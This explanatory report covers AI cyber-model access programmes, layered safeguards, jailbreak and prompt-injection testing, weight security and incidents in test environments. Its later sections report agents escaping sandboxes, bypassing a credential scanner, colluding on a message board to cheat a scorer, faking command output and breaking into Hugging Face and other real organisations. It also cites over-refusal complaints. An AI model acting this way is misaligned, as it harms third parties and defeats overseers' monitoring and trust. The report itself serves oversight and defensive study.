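Other assumptions make the head start look too long. The table counts the time after public release as part of the head start, which is right only if the public safeguards hold. If attackers find a reliable jailbreak on day 90, the partners' lead is 60 days, however slow the open-weight developers are. The lead could end even sooner if someone steals the model or a rival releases an equally capable hosted model with weak filters.

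Repairs also take time. If users need 60 days to receive and install a fix after someone finds a flaw, partners facing a four-month lag must find the flaw by day 60. Only flaws they find in the first 30 of their 90 days would therefore be fixed in time. In Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project with the security firm Trail of Bits, reviewers identified 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of these, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, though some of the issues may be harmless, and users still have to install the patches.

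Partners also cannot be sure how long their early access will last. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for at least 63 days before Fable 5 came out, but those that joined on 2 June had a week at most. That day, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company went from that position to a public release. Fable's filters may have been almost ready on 2 June. If they worked, the partners kept their lead over attackers after the public release.

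### Objections to selective access

Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest technology companies and largest security firms, and these compete with companies that Anthropic did not choose. Early access is also useful for marketing. Zafran (2026), a security company, announced on its blog that Anthropic had selected it for early access to "Mythos-class" capabilities. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits, which is a good reason to include organisations whose software is widely used. But this does not do much to help a security firm whose competitor can use early access to offer customers a better service. Published criteria and open applications make the process fairer, and Anthropic's October programme has both.

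Small defenders may lack the staff to apply for access or to use it well. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have approved. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. It aims to spend this within six months, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

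Small organisations can also get the models through products they already buy. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major security providers in August, CyberScoop reported, and by September its partners offered more than 35 products and services. A small water company has few people to check the models' findings, so these products are probably more useful to it than direct access. The searches can be expensive even for a large team. OpenAI's work on Linux cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

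Foreign institutions have had some access since the wider programme began. The June expansion of Glasswing included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But their access depends on the US government as well as the developer. Later that month the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and when it eased them, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. OpenAI's billion-dollar programme also started in the United States, with plans to extend it to partner countries. The US can argue that having fewer foreign users gives hostile states fewer chances to get the model. But a European hospital that meets all the developer's criteria may still have to wait to find flaws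 that attackers could already be looking for.

Vetting also loses much of its value if someone steals or resells an approved account. Reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview had already led to an investigation by the time OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. Hardware keys and approved networks make stolen passwords much less useful. In its two higher tiers, Anthropic also limits the number of users and does not allow API keys, the codes that let software connect to an account. It forbids customers to offer the model to others without permission. None of this stops an approved employee from misusing the model, so the developer has to monitor use to catch it, and exemptions from record-keeping make that harder.

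Outside researchers have the most persistent complaints. Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a commentary published by DeepLearning.AI, listed frequent refusals of harmless science questions among users' complaints about Fable 5.

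Developers have responded by making their filters more precise and adding ways to apply for access. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and said the safeguards were just as robust. It also runs a separate verification programme for life scientists. But independent security researchers can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development.

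Restricting access also makes it harder to check what developers claim about their models. International Business Times noted that independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results was limited. Outsiders can examine the flaws that OpenAI reports and the patches it proposes, but they need the company's approval to repeat its tests on the model.

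## How do safeguards on a released model work, and how often do they fail?

Safeguards are measures that make a deployed model harder to misuse. Once a developer opens a model to ordinary customers, it has to use them to judge what customers ask and what the model answers. Anthropic told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Several imperfect layers can protect a model well, but only if an attack that beats one of them usually fails against another.

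### The layers in order

In the first layer of safeguards, the developer checks who is opening an account and can apply stricter rules to some accounts than to others. SpaceXAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, told GAO that its moderation policies vary and that paid American accounts are a lower risk than free or foreign ones. That may well be true on average, but a determined attacker can pay for a subscription. The developer can also set rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time. These help because an attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find one that works, and checking each request doesn't limit the number of attempts.

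The request then reaches an input classifier, which can block it before the main model answers. This helps against people who are good at persuading a model to comply, because the classifier only produces a score and does not hold a conversation. The classifier is weak against harmful requests that look harmless.

The model itself may still refuse a request that gets past the outer filters. Refusal training can cover subjects that nobody has built a classifier for. The two protections are separate, so Daybreak Blue users still get refusals even without the outer filters.

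A model that refuses more dangerous requests often refuses more harmless ones too. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues measured this in *FORTRESS* with 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts and a harmless version of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risky answers but 22 for refusing harmless requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4. OpenAI's o1 did fairly well on both, with 22 and 5, so developers can reduce one problem without making the other much worse.

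An output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway. It catches dangerous answers to questions that looked innocent enough to pass the input classifier. It does not help when each answer is harmless on its own but the answers are dangerous together.

These checks take seconds, while reviewing flagged conversations may take hours or days. The reviewers may be people or other models. If the developer has kept the records, they can compare a conversation with the user's earlier ones and with those from other accounts, and so may notice a criminal project that someone has spread over many ordinary requests.

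If the reviewers conclude that a user is dangerous, the developer can close the account. This does more than filtering a single request, which the user can rephrase, but a banned user can still open another account or switch to a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model. Once they switch, only a warning to other companies or the police can help. Such a warning is the most intrusive measure, because the developer shares private conversations that it may have misread.

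### Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the most detailed evidence on filters comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

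The researchers used a model without refusal training to write example requests and answers for both sides of the list. They translated and rephrased the examples, added jailbreak attempts that another model had invented, and trained the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, they can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for real ones from criminals.

Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and cannot tell which are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only once is not much use to them.

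Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic, 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

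Even if each attempt had only an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 16 attempts would be slightly more likely than not to succeed at least once. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic also released a public demonstration for people to attack from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults, had found one universal jailbreak.

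The first system judged questions and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper one in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges.

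In the final version, this first check is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the main model produces internally as it writes. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

The researchers paid people to attack each design. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

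| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Added computing (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

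Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the final design. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. If the final design were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together, which had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate.

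Anthropic also advertised an 87% fall in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate reported in 2025. The final design's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the first design in the table.

Some experts outside the programme were stronger attackers than the bounty hunters. They found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The final design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much weaker than the models Anthropic sells now, and a partly successful attack on a stronger model could do more harm.

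Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, so an attacker may get past the filters and still receive bad advice. In tests of two jailbreaks, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the answers.

### Why most alarms are false

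Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. If a second filter checks the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones remain flagged.

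| | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Chance that a flagged request is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first filter | 95 | About 50,000 | About 1 in 530 |
| After the second filter | About 90 | About 500 | About 1 in 7 |

If a reviewer can read 100 conversations a day, the developer needs about 500 reviewers to read everything the first filter flags, but only six to read what the second filter also flags. The second filter misses about five dangerous requests a day, in addition to the five that the first filter misses.

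This calculation assumes that the second filter's errors are independent of the first's. In practice, two filters trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes. If one wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the other probably will too. If the second filter kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 10,000 would remain, and only about 1 in 110 flagged requests would be dangerous. The second filter might also keep more of the true alarms, because the dangerous requests that the first filter caught are probably the more obvious ones.

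Errors that both filters make do more harm if the developer blocks every request that either filter flags. Suppose a model receives about 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and each filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If the filters' errors are independent, only one dangerous request gets past both every four days, but false alarms rise to about 100,000 a day. If both filters miss the same requests, five get through every day and the second filter adds no protection.

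Attackers make shared errors more likely because they look for methods that beat the whole system. A CAISI analysis published by NIST found that attacks that beat the more robust models in a competition were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too. That result concerns models, but filters built in similar ways may also share weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues had some success in avoiding shared weaknesses by combining a probe with a separate classifier. The scores from the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than those from two separate classifiers, and the combination gave the best protection.

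At Anthropic's published rates, the final system would send 550,000 of the 10 million requests to the larger classifier and refuse about 5,000. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous requests, 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. A developer therefore cannot sensibly ban everyone whose request a filter blocks, and needs to look at each account's activity over time.

### The GAO tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies, running one test on each chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot refused some requests or triggered other protections, but investigators got usable information from all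 four in less than 12 hours of testing each. GAO published its findings on 18 November but withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan.

GAO called the plans "largely viable". Experts it consulted confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. But the plans contained errors, such as inaccurate maps and a date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.

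GAO agreed with Anthropic that four tests cannshow how often safeguards fail or which chatbot is safest. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured what the chatbots provided beyond an ordinary internet search. GAO said that this comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its investigation. The gap is serious because a chatbot adds little danger if a search engine supplies the same information as quickly. But GAO did show that a persistent user could get past the safeguards on all four products.

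Most of the individual safeguards seem to have worked. One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, a third received harmless answers and another third were refused, and that its chatbot steered others towards something less harmful. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and acknowledged that three fell short of its policies. It also complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. If OpenAI's count is right, much of what ChatGPT contributed may have come from answers that OpenAI's policies allow, which a better filter on individual answers would not have blocked.

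The GAO results do not contradict Anthropic's research, because the published tests of Constitutional Classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while GAO asked about explosives and the power grid. Developers could extend strict filters to these subjects, but false alarms would probably rise because many more people have innocent questions about electricity or public events than about nerve agents.

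A larger investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had similar results. In hundreds of tests from November 2025, they posed as teenagers planning violent attacks. Eight of ten popular chatbots gave practical help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026).

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to compare models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. Account checks do little to prevent this because the user has done nothing wrong.

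Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this benchmark. Attackers took control of it in 2.3% of cases within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can add filters, but must build or buy them itself.

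The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to get a high score without doing the task properly. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Filters that screen customers' requests cannot prevent reward hacking, because the behaviour comes from the model.

Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Scores from a single attempt can hide this, and few developers publish results for repeated attempts. In a comparison of safety documents, including those for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic reported how the success rate of prompt injection changed over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini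 3.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, though Nvidia's poor results suggest that this did not lead to favourable treatment. The 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what customers ask models to do. Benchmarks also become less informative as developers learn to prepare for them, while real attackers keep changing their methods.

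### Response after release

Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson that the company uses monitoring, human review and enforcement to deal with attacks that get through. The GAO tests suggest that these measures can be slow. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake.

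In August 2025, Anthropic published several cases of real misuse. Criminals had used Claude for large-scale extortion, and North Koreans had used it in fake applications for jobs at foreign technology companies. Claude was also involved in the sale of ransomware packages for up to $1,200 each. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These details come from Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT πρόσφερε συνταγές για βόμβες και συμβουλές για hacking*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's reporting.

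No single layer could deal with all three cases. Help with a job application is an ordinary request, so a filter has no reason to block it, but reviewers might notice that one group controls many accounts. An output classifier has a better chance of recognising ransomware code. If it fails, the user already has the code by the time the account is banned, and protecting future victims depends on warning security companies and the police.

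Ardi Janjeva, a researcher at Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, called the examples worrying but said there was not yet a "critical mass" of real cases. More cases had emerged by late 2026. Tom's Guide mentioned attackers who had used AI tools that year to breach government agencies and steal credentials.

Bug bounties help developers find faults before criminals do, including faults outside the classifiers. In Anthropic's first programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but an error elsewhere in the system had let up to 128 more tokens through. Fixing that kind of error does not require retraining.

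A developer that finds a weakness in a classifier can train it on new examples, but must then check that the change has not increased false alarms and should retry the old attacks. After the GAO tests, OpenAI ran the requests behind the 325 responses through GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. It refused the prompts behind the three answers that had fallen short. The results are useful evidence that OpenAI had dealt with known problems, but GAO did not verify them. A real attacker would have changed the requests after the first refusal, so the exercise provides little evidence of how Astra would handle a new attempt.

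Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO investigation and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has called for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement and to update their safeguards regularly. This would go beyond the kind of incident reports California requires. One difficulty will be deciding how certain a company must be before it reports someone. If the law required a report for every flagged request, the police would receive thousands of false alarms a day.

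If a repair will take too long, the developer can roll back to an earlier model, either entirely or for a single subject. Anthropic already does something similar when Fable's classifiers block a request, which it then sends to an older model. The developer can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June on the government's orders. Withdrawal stops attackers from using the model but cuts off every other customer too, including defenders using it to find and repair flaws.

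## How are the weights and the test environments secured?

Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals and run it without the classifiers, account checks and usage logs, which run separately on the developer's servers. Theft would also bypass trusted access. Claude Fable 5.2, the public product, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the restricted one, are the same model, so a thief who stole the first would also have the second.

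A thief who stole the weights would still need expensive hardware to run the model, which rules out many criminals but not a foreign government or a large company. RAND, a US research institute, pointed out that the thief gets the product of the developer's large investments in data, algorithms and computing. The developer may not discover the theft until much later, so defenders may not know that their head start has ended.

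### Keeping the weights from leaving

The simplest way to protect the weights is to let very few people and programs read them. Most researchers can work by sending requests to a model, without being able to copy it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, that reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. The effort covered both staff and automated accounts, because an attacker who takes over either kind gains its access.

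Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and at that moment another program on the machine might read them. Some newer chips reduce this risk by processing data in a sealed-off area and unlocking it only for approved software. This also helps protect the weights from a technician in a rented data centre, provided the chip has no serious flaw.

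Because model weights are so large, developers can also slow their theft by capping the rate of outgoing data. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but nearly 12 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team time to notice. The cap does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and an attacker who finds several routes out can split the weights between them. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can leave only through routes that someone has deliberately opened.

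Insiders are harder to stop because their jobs may require the access that a thief would want. Companies can check employees' backgrounds, require two people to approve any copying, and record which files each person opens. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

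Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also considered running its most important systems on networks with no outside connection. In May it doubted this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused as much on physical security.

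### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, proposed a common scale for this kind of security. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a system should be able to withstand. The report also identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

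| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority for them |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, so even the highest level does not guarantee that the weights are safe.

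In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers' levels on this scale were not publicly stated. The speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If this one person's estimate is right, a determined state agency could probably steal the weights of most frontier models.

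Anthropic hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but it does not give a RAND level and says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. "Most attackers" presumably excludes the strongest state agencies. Anthropic also redacted parts of the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid helping thieves.

Outside checks have mostly covered subjects other than weight security. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, while weight security was in an appendix. Since April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic's claims about its weight security therefore seem to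 rest largely on its own assessment.

A thief may not need the weights if they can learn how to produce a similar model. A follow-up report from RAND applies the five levels to algorithmic insights, the methods that make a model work well. These are harder to protect than weights because they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. According to the report, developers can still reduce the risk substantially, and most may already be taking the measures required at the lower levels.

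### Protection before release

Anthropic staff were using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, so protection that started on release day would have come too late. It would also never cover a model that stays inside the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around the limits of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI had given some staff access to the model, which was designed to work on its own for long periods. It often kept trying when it reached the sandbox's limits, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task came from a public contest whose instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on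 GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the contest had already seen the method it described, and six later record entries cited it.

In another case, the model bypassed a scanner meant to stop it from using a login credential. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time could miss the purpose of the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. The company then replayed some of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The comparison is approximate because the model may not have attempted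 the same things in the replays. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The company published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. It had learned to monitor one form of internal use closely, but other internal work lacked the same protection. Anthropic had gaps too. Its filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

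### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach began in ExploitGym, a test that measures how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended each agent to work separately. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. Many of the tasks shared a login for this service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used the service to leave messages for one another and to get online.

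OpenAI had several chances to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on a series of warnings, which OpenAI's technical report describes in detail.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
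| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly |
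| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |

The agents had been back online for 11 days when OpenAI noticed, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data and products were unaffected. It quarantined the weights of the unreleased research model responsible for most of the activity.

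The most detailed outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

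The most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already found the answers they needed by cheating but expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. The difficulty of the tasks made matters worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident.

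Agents also faked the output of commands in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of those examined. Investigators said the examples they saw were easy to spot, and found no sign that agents had altered the original records. Even so, a developer that relies on transcripts to catch misbehaviour has to store them where the model cannot access them.

OpenAI limited the investigation to agent behaviour between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) noted. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the planned repairs. METR and Redwood took no payment and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had engaged, helped check OpenAI's main findings. The public has only OpenAI's account of most of what it did to prevent another breach.

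OpenAI had left out more protection than the test required. Testers turn off cybersecurity filters because they cannot measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. But monitoring whether an agent leaves its sandbox does not make the assigned task harder. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This finding may overstate how well they would handle something new, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve some of its monitoring.

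OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the test continued even though the alert worked. OpenAI is also putting risky code in stronger sandboxes and surrounding them with two independent layers of network controls, so that one compromised service should no longer let agents escape.

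OpenAI later decided to cut off its most capable systems' internet access before resuming their training, which suggests that the earlier controls had left some routes open.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but developers run many thousands of such tests.

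All six runs used test environments belonging to Irregular, Anthropic's outside tester. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments did have internet access, so the models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out to reach the internet. In one test, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company's website.

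The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but decided that it was not. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

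The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. A letter from Representative Casar's office complained that the incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught them. Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring had largely missed outside tests. It usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

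In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By the end of August, it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models: recklessness and a tendency to explain away unwelcome evidence. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Developers who rely on a model's good behaviour to keep a test safe may be doing so before they have measured that behaviour.

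### What an outside test adds to the risk

Irregular's chief executive had helped write RAND's report on protecting weights, so expertise alone did not prevent the mistake. The problem also affects government testers. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

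An outside test gives more people access to the model, adds network connections, and sometimes creates another copy of the model. How much risk this adds depends on how the test is set up.

| How the tester gets access | What has to be protected | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sends requests to the developer's servers | Accounts and keys, often for a model with reduced safeguards | A stolen key works until the developer notices and cancels it |
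| Works on the developer's premises | Confidential material that the visitors see | The developer has more control over what they can examine |
| Runs a copy on its own computers | The weights themselves | A theft from the tester does as much damage as one from the developer |

A tester that holds the weights needs security as strong as the developer's. One that only sends requests still needs a secure sandbox and tight control of its access keys. Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview reportedly got in through a third-party vendor on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. An intruder who reached a reduced-safeguard model this way would not need a jailbreak.

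After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers must keep the access keys outside it. They must check the configuration before every test and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They must also confirm that the tasks can be solved, since models given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to succeed.

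The instructions must tell the model where it may not go, rather than claim that it has no internet access. If the model breaks those limits, a monitor must end the test and alert a person. Anthropic has resumed outside tests with these rules in place and says it follows them itself. It has given more detail about what testers must do than about how it will check that they do it.

Alongside these rules, which mainly cover what the model might do, confidentiality terms restrict what people can reveal. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators worked on site, and the company could remove sensitive details from their report. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance gives readers a rough idea of what information they lost to confidentiality, which a developer's own redactions do not.

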